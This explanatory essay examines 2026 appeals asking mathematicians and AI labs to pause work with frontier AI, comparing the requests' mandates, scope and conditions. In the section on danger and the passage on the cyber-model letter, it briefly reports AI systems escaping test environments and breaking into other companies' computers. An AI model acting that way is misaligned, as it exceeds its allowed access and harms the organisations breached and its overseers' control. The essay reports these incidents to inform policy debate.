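# Should Researchers Pause Their Work with Powerful AI When Asked To? Weighing Outside Requests against Scientific Freedom

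## What a request to pause is and which researchers receive one

To request a pause is to ask researchers to stop some part of their work for a time. Advocacy groups, professional bodies, governments and colleagues make such requests about the use, testing or building of the most capable AI systems. Mathematicians received several in the autumn of 2026, after AI companies began publishing solutions to famous open problems and many in the field objected to how the companies went about it.

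A number theorist might use ChatGPT most working days to search the literature and try out steps of a proof. On 7 October 2026, she would have found a guest post on the blog of Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal (the highest award in mathematics), titled *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It came from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which mathematicians had launched the month before, and it responded to more than 700 manuscripts that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had put online the previous day. The full text, which also appears in the association's *Statements* (2026), ends with an appeal to mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI".

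She has a subscription with OpenAI but no contract, and it is unclear whether that counts as working with the company, because the appeal does not define the phrase. The closest thing to a definition is in the Association for Human Mathematics' *Members*, where AHM's own members pledge not to give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity. Paying for a chatbot is not on that list, although a strict reader could argue that typing an unpublished idea into ChatGPT hands over mathematical knowledge. The appeal also sets no date or condition after which she could start again. If she moved to Claude, the model of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, she would comply with the wording while changing almost nothing about how she does mathematics.

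### Pause, moratorium, boycott, abstention

People use these four words loosely. The differences that matter to someone deciding whether to agree are who can end the stop, and when.

A pause is a voluntary stop to a defined kind of work that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. OpenAI's handling of one result from October 2026 resembles this, though it paused publication rather than research. The company announced that its model had put Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics, on a sound mathematical footing, but it did not publish the 1,147-page proof. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists holds the text and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. It is therefore clear what has stopped, what would end the pause, and which five people decide. The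 condition is weak, however, because nobody outside the committee can tell how close its members are to being convinced.

A moratorium is a pause that a whole field or group of laboratories agrees to, or that an authority declares. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, nine unpaid mathematicians and physicists hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked AI laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. If OpenAI alone had agreed to stop until it released its model, that would have been a pause, which it could have ended at any time. If OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors had agreed together, it would have been a moratorium, and a laboratory that resumed early would have broken its agreement with the others.

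A boycott is a refusal to deal with a named organisation in order to change what it does. Mathematicians have tried this before. *Mathematicians urge cutting ties with police* (Inside Higher Ed, 2020) reported that more than 1,500 people had signed a letter calling on mathematicians to stop collaborating with police departments, particularly on software that predicts where crime will happen. Boycotters decide when to end a boycott based on the other side's conduct, and they can disagree about what conduct would be enough. Tarik Aougab, one of the letter's writers, said he personally wanted the police abolished. A signatory who shared that view could never resume work with a police department, but one who objected only to the software could do so once the department dropped it. AHM's appeal is a boycott call in this sense, even if its readers call it something else.

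An abstention is an open-ended personal decision not to use a tool, whatever others do. AHM has an "AI-free caucus" for members who do not use AI models in their research at all, and 532 of AHM's 808 members belonged to it in early October. They are not bargaining with OpenAI, so no concession from the company would end their abstention, and each member can end it alone. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, an October 2026 article on the association, describes the two levels of commitment as "vegetarian" and "vegan". Sam Raskin, a professor at Yale, chose the vegetarian level (no work for AI companies, no AI-written texts) because he was unsure about occasional use of AI for simple tasks.

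Confusing pauses, boycotts and abstentions leads people to make promises they did not intend. A researcher who answers a boycott call by giving up AI has done much more than was asked. One who agrees to "pause" without naming a date or condition for resuming has started something closer to an abstention, and will later have to justify ending it.

### Frontier models and internal models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI systems of its time. "General" means that the same system can do different kinds of tasks, such as drafting text, writing computer code and attempting proofs. A system that was a frontier model a year ago may be ordinary now.

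An internal model is a frontier model that its developer uses but has not released. Outsiders may get to read its output, but they cannot run it or check how the work was done, for instance by counting how many similar problems it failed on. A model stops being internal when it is released. In August 2026, Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* described ten advances in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI had obtained with Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, when it was already training a successor. Within a few weeks, the same request about "internal models" would have stopped applying to Astra and started applying to its successor.

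That successor shows how quickly the work has come to depend on such systems. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, besides the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The Indian Express counted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results in the October release that followed. These are OpenAI's claims, and their quality is uneven. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, about 42 per cent of the main results had passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each logical step. OpenAI conceded that the others might contain errors and withdrew three papers the day after the release.

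Anthropic's largest claim is also still being examined. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, had announced in October a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, produced using an unreleased version of Claude. The proof would fill some 250,000 pages, and experts were still trying to make sense of it.

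Researchers outside mathematics depend on released models, and their dependence is harder to measure. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, list drafting manuscripts, debugging code, summarising literature, designing experiments and forming hypotheses among the things researchers now do with AI. They also cite a finding that only 1.5 per cent of medical manuscripts disclose any use of language models, while estimates of undisclosed use vary widely. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found one invented reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, against one for every 2,828 in 2023. The audit counted errors rather than users, but the increase is consistent with AI use spreading faster than anyone has recorded it. A group that asks "researchers who use AI" to stop therefore does not know how many people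 it is addressing.

### What stopping would consist of

The same appeal asks for very different things depending on where a researcher stands in relation to the company.

The largest group is probably people who use a public model, some of whom are not academics. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* describes Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder who in July 2026 asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough", prodded it each time it failed, and ended up with a counterexample to a hypothesis about flows in networks. For a user, stopping means closing the account or keeping it for letters and travel bookings but not for research, and nobody else can see whether the user has stopped. Work already under way makes stopping awkward, because a half-written paper may rest on a lemma that the model suggested, and co-authors may want to carry on. AHM asks its members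 to tell their collaborators about their commitments, which at least deals with the difficulty over co-authors.

An outside academic with early access to an internal model depends on the developer's permission. To pause, the researcher would stop sending problems and feedback and hand back the login. They could then no longer recheck earlier results, and any promise of confidentiality would probably outlast their access. Few people hold this position, and geography is one reason. The Simons Foundation (2026), a major funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme on 15 October. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply models and computing to the researchers it supports. OpenAI promised access to "our models" but did not specify whether that included unreleased ones. Infobae's *Matemáticos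 temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reported that Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a member of AHM, pointed out that no institution in her native Romania can apply.

Some paid consultants write test problems for AI companies, which have paid around $5,000 per problem, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford turned down one such invitation in April 2025 because he thought the testing should be public and independent. Other mathematicians are paid to turn a model's raw output into Lean code or a readable paper. Tao has said that Anthropic pays mathematicians for this, and he objects that the company gets to choose who writes the article, Infobae reported. A consultant can stop by declining the next contract and finishing, returning or abandoning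 the current one, as its terms allow. Raskin complains of constantly hearing about leading mathematicians who are paid by AI companies and don't necessarily disclose it, though this is hearsay. Nobody would notice if a mathematician with an undisclosed tie quit, so the mathematician would have to disclose the tie for the stop to influence anyone.

Refusing to write up results also differs from stopping the research behind them. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard helped prepare a human-written version of an OpenAI result on distances between points in the plane (The Washington Post mentions no fee), and she sits on the advisory group that asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. These roles are consistent because the model has already produced the proof by the time someone writes it up, and her refusal would leave a proof that fewer people could read.

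An employee who trains or tests models can decline a project, ask for a transfer or resign. The employer normally decides whether to halt a training run, so the run continues when one employee stops. Stopping can also be the wrong choice for some employees, such as those who work on safety. In July 2026, at the ceremony where he received his field's top prize, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. Taken literally, an appeal to stop working with OpenAI covers that work too.

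Some researchers are in more than one of these positions. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge produced three proofs in September 2026 using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster would have to give up Codex to stop working with OpenAI, and he might also lose a co-author if he agreed to stop working with AI companies in general.

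### Who asks, and what the researcher then has to decide

Requesters, the bodies that ask for a pause, differ in what they can do if researchers refuse. AHM, an advocacy group, can persuade and publish the names of supporters. The advisory group AGMAI has even less power over the people it addresses. Hairer (2026), one of its nine members, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that its role is purely advisory and that the laboratories can ignore it.

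Professional bodies have more standing and usually make more general requests. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026. The declaration urges mathematicians to weigh the ethical consequences of their research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*), but leaves each of them to judge what is harmful.

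Colleagues can also act as a group. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by late September. It concludes that the companies and the mathematical community must address the problems urgently. This is a complaint and not yet a request to stop, though a young mathematician might take it as one. Funders and regulators differ from colleagues because a funder controls money and a regulator may be able to follow a request with an order. These groups also don't all encourage the same thing. The number theorist who read AHM's appeal on 7 October could, eight days later, read the Simons Foundation's announcement of money and AI tools for people like her.

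To decide what to do, she has to answer several questions, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. What exactly does the request ask, of whom, and who is making it?
2. Are the reasons true, and do they support stopping, as opposed to working differently?
3. Does scientific freedom, meaning the freedom to choose research questions and methods and to publish results within law and ethics, protect the work, and does the request have any force beyond persuasion?
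4. If she stops, will someone else do the same work anyway?
5. What did researchers achieve when they paused their work in the past?
6. What would stopping cost her, her students and her field?
7. Should she agree, agree in part, refuse, or promise to stop only if enough others do, and how would she carry that out?

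## How to read a request: the 2026 appeals to mathematicians and AI researchers

The number theorist cannot decide whether to comply until she knows what she has been asked, and news reports are a poor guide. Several reports from 2026 describe promises that nobody made, or demands that the signatories had taken care to leave out. The original texts are mostly short, and five questions bring out what matters in them:

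1. Who is asking, and with what mandate? Signatures, a survey or a vote can each give a group some claim to speak for others. A signature count shows how many people agreed with a text, but not how many disagreed or never saw it.
2. Whom do they address? If a group asks companies to stop and a university researcher carries on, she has refused nothing.
3. What exactly do they want stopped? Using a model, testing problems on it and working with its maker are different activities, and many researchers do only one of them.
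4. Until when? If the requester gives no date or condition, the researcher has to decide for herself when she has done enough.
5. What do they ask for in its place? This is often the longest part of the text, and a researcher can adopt it even if she declines to stop.

### June to September: principles, then a complaint

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a conference in September 2025. Harris (2026) reports in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that some 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists met in Leiden for a week, and that 16 of them, including him, then began drafting the declaration. They released it on 2 June 2026, after eight months of work and much consultation.

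Since the 16 came together at a conference, their claim to speak for the field rests mostly on the support their text gained afterwards. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,100 people had signed it by 11 June. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* gives a later count of 4,440. The drafters also argued over the wording at length. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reported that Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI and one of the 16, said he had probably never seen so much debate over so short a text. It therefore seems fair to treat the limits on what the text asks for as deliberate.

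The drafters make separate lists of recommendations for four audiences: individual mathematicians, mathematical organisations and funders, policymakers, and AI companies. They don't tell any of them to stop using AI, and only two passages come close to such a request. They write in the preamble that mathematicians have a choice about whether and how to adopt AI.

In a passage on tools, the drafters ask mathematicians to consider whether a tool's developer respects the values in the declaration, whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would do, and whether to use such tools at all. They add that protecting those values may be worth a delay in getting results. A mathematician who considers these questions and decides to keep using ChatGPT has done what the drafters asked.

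The other passage contains the advice to withdraw from harmful work if necessary. The sentence before it concerns mathematics applied to warfare, oppression, mass surveillance and the undermining of democracy, so "harmful work" means research that contributes to such things, not AI work in general. The advice could still apply to some people who work with AI companies, because the drafters argue elsewhere that models trained on mathematical proofs end up in products sold for those same purposes. Someone who writes training problems for a company would have to decide whether that link is strong enough to make their work harmful in this sense.

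The drafters set no end date because they haven't asked for a stop. They note that the text reflects technology and practice as of May 2026, before most of the events that mathematicians were arguing about by the autumn.

Most of the declaration is about what to do instead. Individual mathematicians should add a section to their papers disclosing the tools they used, search for and credit the earlier work behind an AI-assisted result, and take full responsibility for its correctness. Professional organisations should get legal help for members who negotiate with companies, and support research laboratories independent of industry. Governments should regulate the industry and pay for public computing. The number theorist could follow all the recommendations for individuals without giving up any tool, provided she had thought about her choice.

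The Fields medallists' statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, followed on 11 September, three days after OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. That claim also set off a dispute over credit. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reported the medallists' argument that mathematics aims at "conceptual understanding and insight" as well as solved problems, and that the "mass production" of AI-generated proofs endangers the human culture that produces that understanding. The 25 medallists had no formal mandate, only their standing in the subject and the thousands of endorsements that followed.

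In the passages that Howlett and Hairer quote, the statement is a complaint, not a request to stop, so endorsing it commits a researcher to very little about her own work. Tao, who signed it, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before. By the week of the statement he was calling the video "that infamous advertisement" on his blog, but changing his opinion of the company did not commit him to avoiding its products.

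The statement did get a reaction, though. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians, and this led to the first explicit request to stop.

### AGMAI asks the companies to stop testing

OpenAI wanted an external advisory board. The mathematicians it approached preferred to set up their own group, and OpenAI agreed, according to AGMAI. The mathematicians then invited others, bringing the group to nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Ulrike Tillmann. Tillmann is also a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union and wrote the union's note endorsing the Leiden Declaration.

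Hairer has described the terms because rumours began as soon as the group was announced. Only the nine members take part in its discussions, and the Institute for Advanced Study provides legal, computing and communications support. The members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public or whom they may consult, apart from what he calls the obvious confidentiality requirements. Critics could still point out that OpenAI chose whom to approach first, and that confidentiality means the group may know things it cannot share with the people it is trying to represent. Hairer concedes that nine people are not a representative sample of mathematicians.

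He also expected the companies to use the group's words for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because he thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites, and partly because he had just signed a statement demanding that the companies act. Jerome Buzzi, replying under the post, doubted that advising AI companies was very useful. He argued that if they had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help meet them.

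OpenAI wanted advice on a fairly narrow set of questions. Its September announcement presented the group as a guide to reviewing and communicating emerging results. On its own site, AGMAI described its current task as advising the company on how to coordinate the release of a large number of results that OpenAI's internal model had already produced. Neither description covers whether OpenAI should be running the model on such problems, or how fast.

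At the top of their recommendations of 29 September, the nine members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence wrote, "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The group was entitled to ask this, since its stated purpose is to advise companies on how they interact with mathematical research. But OpenAI had asked only how to publish, so it could take the advice on publishing and leave the request to stop unanswered.

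The request that OpenAI stop is in AGMAI's own voice and should not be attributed to the more than 600 people who replied to its survey. The survey concerned a case in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details, and AGMAI asked what a responsible release would look like. The request to stop comes before the recommendations on release that AGMAI drew from the replies. The group says that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported those recommendations, but a plurality can be less than half, and the respondents had chosen to fill in an online form.

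The request itself leaves some things open:

- "Proprietary" would literally include the public version of ChatGPT, because OpenAI owns it. The group's preceding sentences complain about models that remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community, so it almost certainly means internal models.
- The group doesn't define "advanced" in the request. An open problem from a research paper surely qualifies, and an exercise from a graduate textbook may not.
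- It gives no end date, but the complaint about access suggests a condition. If a company released the model, or gave outside researchers proper access to it, most of the objection would disappear. The Indian Express summarised the group's worry as a two-tier system in which the laboratories outrun everyone else.

The group's request is addressed to AI companies, not to mathematicians who use released models. A mathematician with early access to an internal model is in a less comfortable position, because when she submits a hard problem, she helps the company do what the group has asked it to stop doing.

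Nearly all of what follows assumes that the companies will carry on. The group says it wrote its recommendations with current practice in mind. If someone at the company fully understands a result, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as any mathematician would. For results that nobody understands yet, the group asks the company to:

- search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced the ideas, even if the model found them independently;
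- have a model rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements;
- deposit the papers promptly in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of computing;
- formalise the proofs as far as possible, and state clearly where this hasn't happened;
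- explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

The company should also help pay for the work of understanding the results, and existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money. A researcher who cooperates with an AI company could make her help conditional on the company following this list.

### OpenAI's October release and the call to drop the company

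OpenAI published its results a week later, on 6 October, and claimed solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The 722 manuscripts average about two per group of results, so 722 is not the number of problems solved.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) wrote on 7 October that the release proved OpenAI had disregarded the "central premise" of the advisory group's position, that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. This is partly right, because OpenAI published many results from the kind of model the group had objected to, and reports of the release mention no promise to stop.

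But the release is weak evidence that OpenAI kept testing after the group asked it to stop. The company had reported more than 100 solved problems by 21 September, so at least some of the work predated the request. The group's principles also said that a company with significant results should publish them responsibly and as soon as possible, so withholding the manuscripts would have gone against them.

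The better complaint is about how OpenAI published. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* reported that OpenAI had promised to take the group's advice into account but then seemed to depart from much of it, and that papers of this kind are often hastily written and hard to follow. OpenAI answered its critics mainly on procedure. It put the manuscripts in a repository on GitHub, a website for hosting code, with rules for revising and citing them, and pointed out that it was consulting AGMAI on good practice. Those rules meet part of what the group asked for, but the group also wanted a repository outside any AI company's control, and OpenAI manages this one itself.

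OpenAI also offered support by backing a Simons Foundation programme, but this does not answer the request to stop testing. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026), an article from a small French outlet, presents the backing as the company's counter to AHM, which is a guess about motive. Working through an established foundation resembles what AGMAI recommended, and would resemble it more closely if the programme paid people to explain the released proofs.

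The five questions give a different result for AHM's own request that mathematicians "discontinue their work with OpenAI". The association's communications working group signed the statement, and its text does not mention a vote of the members. AHM had 752 members at about that time, according to The Indian Express, so even a unanimous vote would have represented far fewer people than had endorsed the medallists' statement. The request may still be right, but presenting it as the view of the profession would be misleading.

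AGMAI had addressed companies, whereas AHM addressed all mathematicians. AHM's members had little to change, because they had already promised not to work for any AI company. The people with a new decision to make were non-members with some tie to OpenAI, such as consultants, early-access testers and perhaps ordinary subscribers. In place of such ties, AHM asked for a return to "a vision of science that centers human understanding", a goal researchers could share without knowing what to do differently.

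If she wants to comply, she could write to AHM and ask whether a subscription counts as work with OpenAI, and what OpenAI would have to do for AHM to withdraw the request. If AHM has no answer to the second question, she will have to set her own condition or accept that she is leaving for good.

### What AHM's members have promised

Many reports conflate AHM's appeal with the pledges members make when they join, and then overstate the pledges. AHM's founding announcement, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), requires every member to make two pledges, one about company work and one about AI-generated texts. A third, to abstain from using AI in "core mathematical activities", is optional.

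As worded, the two required pledges would let a member ask Claude to search the literature, find a gap in an argument or even suggest a proof, as long as she wrote the paper herself and did no work for Anthropic. Only the optional pledge rules out these uses, and the announcement does not specify which activities are "core".

By 21 October AHM had 1,008 members, of whom 654 had taken the optional pledge, according to Actu Alt Plus, the only outlet to give the split for that date. The other 354, about 35 per cent, had not promised to keep AI out of their research. This share is close to that of early October, so the figures are at least consistent. There seems to be no later published count.

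iXBT Live's *Более 1000 математиков обязались отказаться от использования ИИ в своих исследованиях* says in its Russian headline that more than 1,000 mathematicians have pledged to give up AI in their research, and the article repeats that everyone who joins makes this promise. Based on the count for 21 October, this overstates the number by more than half. The article also changes the pledge about AI-generated texts into one about research created with AI, which would cover far more work. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* makes the same claim in its headline, but its text correctly explains that the third pledge is optional.

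That article also gets the order of events wrong. It lists the October release among the events that led to AHM's creation, but AHM announced itself on 12 September, and Howlett reports that the effort was under way before the Navier–Stokes claim. The release may well have helped AHM grow. La Nación's *Más de 800 matemáticos cuestionan a OpenAI* put membership above 800 soon after the statement, and by 21 October it was about a third higher than the 752 that The Indian Express had reported. Press coverage could also account for some of the growth.

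Because of these mistakes, a mathematician who would gladly promise not to work for AI companies might stay out of AHM, believing that joining means giving up a tool she relies on. If she did join, a colleague who saw her name on the members' list might wrongly accuse her of breaking her word when she mentioned using Claude. Anyone who cites the count as evidence of support for abstention should use 654 and note that joining is free and open to anyone, so neither figure is a verified count of working mathematicians.

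### Appeals to a government and to AI laboratories

The mathematicians' appeals mostly concern mathematics. Two others from 2026 deal with AI development in general, and both are useful for comparison because they call for something other than a halt to research.

Employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. The copy reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists 1,224 of them. The employees warn that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing progress if necessary.

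Preparing for a slowdown is easily confused with starting one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories were not asking any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told her that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, with a third party to help if the time came. According to the experts Nolan cited, the letter was addressed to a government because a company that slows down alone may fall behind less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral party to check that all of them are slowing down.

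The letter's signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. But by a rough count that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn headcounts, signatories made up 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior people at these companies want a way to slow down, but much weaker evidence that their workforces do. Employees who signed it did not promise to stop any of their own work.

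The October letter on cyber-capable models is closer to an ordinary safety rule. Its signatories are AI and cybersecurity researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent figures in the field. They numbered more than 200 at the launch, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, and 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). The signatories ask organisations that develop, deploy or test models able to find and exploit software weaknesses to "air-gap" those models, or physically disconnect them from the internet, as the initial default.

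Researchers would therefore have to cut the connection, but they could continue their work offline. The request fits the incidents that prompted it. InfoCom reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies, after a testing partner's environment had been left online by mistake. The signatories also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a record of failures, which companies would have to report.

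Here, too, a headline goes further than the reported request. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) adds "until they are proven safe", which sounds like a definite condition for reconnecting. In InfoCom's account, disconnection is a starting point, and the signatories want organisations to limit what models that stay connected may do, because no one can predict their behaviour well. They describe finding the right balance as an unsolved problem for AI researchers and security specialists to work on together, so there is no agreed test for safety.

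The letter applies to some academics as much as to OpenAI, because a university group that measures how well models can hack is also an organisation that tests them. To comply, such a group would have to rebuild its test environment to work offline, and some experiments would become slower or impossible. That is still a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the research.

### The six appeals side by side

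The table lists the appeals in date order. Only AHM asks individual researchers to end their dealings with a company.

| Appeal | Who asks, with what mandate | Whom they address | What they want stopped | Until when | What they ask for in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, 2 June | 16 drafters; International Mathematical Union endorsement; 4,440 signatories at a later count | Mathematicians, their organisations and funders, policymakers, AI companies | No use of AI as such; harmful work "if necessary", as each mathematician judges | No date | Disclosure of tools, proper credit, public laboratories and computing, regulation |
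| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | 1,224 employees of AI companies; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | US government | Nothing now | Not applicable | An international effort to build tools for slowing AI development |
| *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 11 September | 25 Fields medallists; nearly 8,000 endorsements | AI companies and mathematicians | Nothing specific | Not applicable | Urgent action on the problems described |
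| Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, 29 September | Nine unpaid experts; more than 600 survey replies, on how to release results | AI companies | Testing advanced problems on proprietary models that outsiders cannot use | No date; wider access would probably meet the objection | Responsible release, and funding for human understanding |
| Association for Human Mathematics, 7 October | Communications working group of an association with 752 members at about that time | All mathematicians | "Their work with OpenAI" | No date or condition | A return to science centred on human understanding |
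| Letter on cyber-capable models, October | AI and cybersecurity researchers; 499 signatures by 19 October | Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models | Internet connection, as an initial default | No agreed test for reconnecting | Stronger containment, alignment research, an international body, incident reports |

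## Whether the reasons given support a pause

These appeals give different reasons for researchers to stop, or at least hesitate. Some people think the work is dangerous, and others think it speeds up a race between companies. AHM and the Fields medallists are mostly concerned about mathematics itself, and AHM also doesn't want its members to be complicit in the AI industry's other wrongs.

The number theorist could accept all of this and still not know whether to stop, because a harm can be real without her work adding to it. So for each reason, she should ask whether stopping would reduce the harm. This is a separate question from whether somebody else would do the work in her place.

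### Danger

The argument from danger became more persuasive on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI, so he fears they could soon lead to a threat of human extinction. He compared the announcement to a private company reporting a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is below weapons grade but comes from a production line that might reach it. He also noted that people had named the problem as a warning sign in advance, which makes it harder to argue that AI had just found another famous problem that happened to suit it.

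The Understanding AI newsletter article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* took this possibility seriously but also raised another, that the ability to prove the hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. This second possibility has some merit, because Lean will reject every bad proof even if a model makes thousands of them, while few decisions outside mathematics can be checked so easily and reliably.

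Nobody knows which view is right, and that is reason enough to worry about what companies do with their internal models. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was more to blame than the technology, according to the Truthout opinion article *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, because it had disabled safeguards before the test and neglected routine monitoring. Either way, the harm came from a company testing its own systems.

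When the number theorist asks the public version of ChatGPT to check a lemma, she takes no part in a test like that. The risks she runs are smaller, such as letting a subtle error into a paper, and she can deal with them by checking carefully. (A virologist would have more to think about, because her subject can be dangerous whatever tools she uses.)

Her use may still contribute to the training of later models. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that the company could not rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. If that can happen, her chats could make the next model very slightly better. If her subscription lets her keep them out of training, she can prevent this without giving up the tool.

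Someone who supplies problems for an internal model is closer to the danger. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents (copies of the model working together) at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they could execute code. The company says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout, but outsiders have only its word for this. An academic who provides material for such runs makes them more worthwhile for the company, so withdrawing could reduce the risk a little, although a tester who looks for dangerous behaviour could increase it by leaving. The danger argument therefore supports AGMAI's request to companies more than AHM's request to mathematicians, but neither group relied mainly on it.

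### The race between companies

In an AFP report carried by Geo.tv in June, Michael Harris, one of the drafters of the Leiden Declaration, described "a competition to the death" between the main laboratories, which he thinks are using mathematics to attract investment. OpenAI's own account of its September result supports his view fairly well. On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It then set its new internal model to work on all the problems that were still open.

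The rumours turned out to be exaggerated, but the effort they inspired was still expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", while Truthout gives $15–20 million without naming a source. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Elijah Fender, a mathematics professor quoted in *A.I. Is Finally Good At Math. How Excited Should We Really Be?*, an article in the student newspaper The Watchdog, thinks the company's real reward is the press coverage.

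Researchers can contribute to this race by supplying problems, tests, prestige and publicity, and making hard mathematics benchmarks involves most of these. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, which a company uses to compare models. Each problem has to be one that current models fail and whose answer is easy to check. It should also be unpublished, since a model might otherwise have met it in training. The company's engineers learn from the scores which of their changes helped, and its publicists can cite the scores when a model launches. A mathematician who writes a problem for $5,000 helps with both the engineering and the publicity, even if the company never trains a model on that problem.

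The mathematician may not know which company she is helping. *Организация, занимающаяся бенчмаркингом ИИ, подверглась критике*, a short item on the Russian media platform МирТесен, reports that an organisation developing mathematics benchmarks was slow to disclose funding from OpenAI, and that some people in the AI community accused it of improper conduct. Someone who wanted nothing to do with OpenAI could have contributed to the project without knowing who funded it.

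A good argument for making benchmarks anyway is that without hard, independent tests, the public has to rely on companies' claims about their own models, and governments have little evidence of how fast AI is improving. This is a reason to prefer public tests to private ones, though a company's engineers can also learn from a public score.

Companies also depend less on specially written problems now. As Truthout complains, they treat famous open problems as benchmarks, and those are free to use. OpenAI gave its agents variants of the official Navier–Stokes problem, which Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote up for the Clay institute. Mathematicians who stop writing test problems today therefore withhold less than they would have a year or two ago.

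Prestige is harder for a company to replace. A company needs respected people to explain and vouch for a proof that nobody understands, so a famous mathematician who refuses to appear in a promotional video may slow the race slightly, while an ordinary subscriber has no such effect. Even for famous mathematicians, AHM's appeal has a weakness, because it names only OpenAI. If they all lent their prestige to Anthropic instead, the race would continue with a different company favoured to win.

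### Loss of understanding

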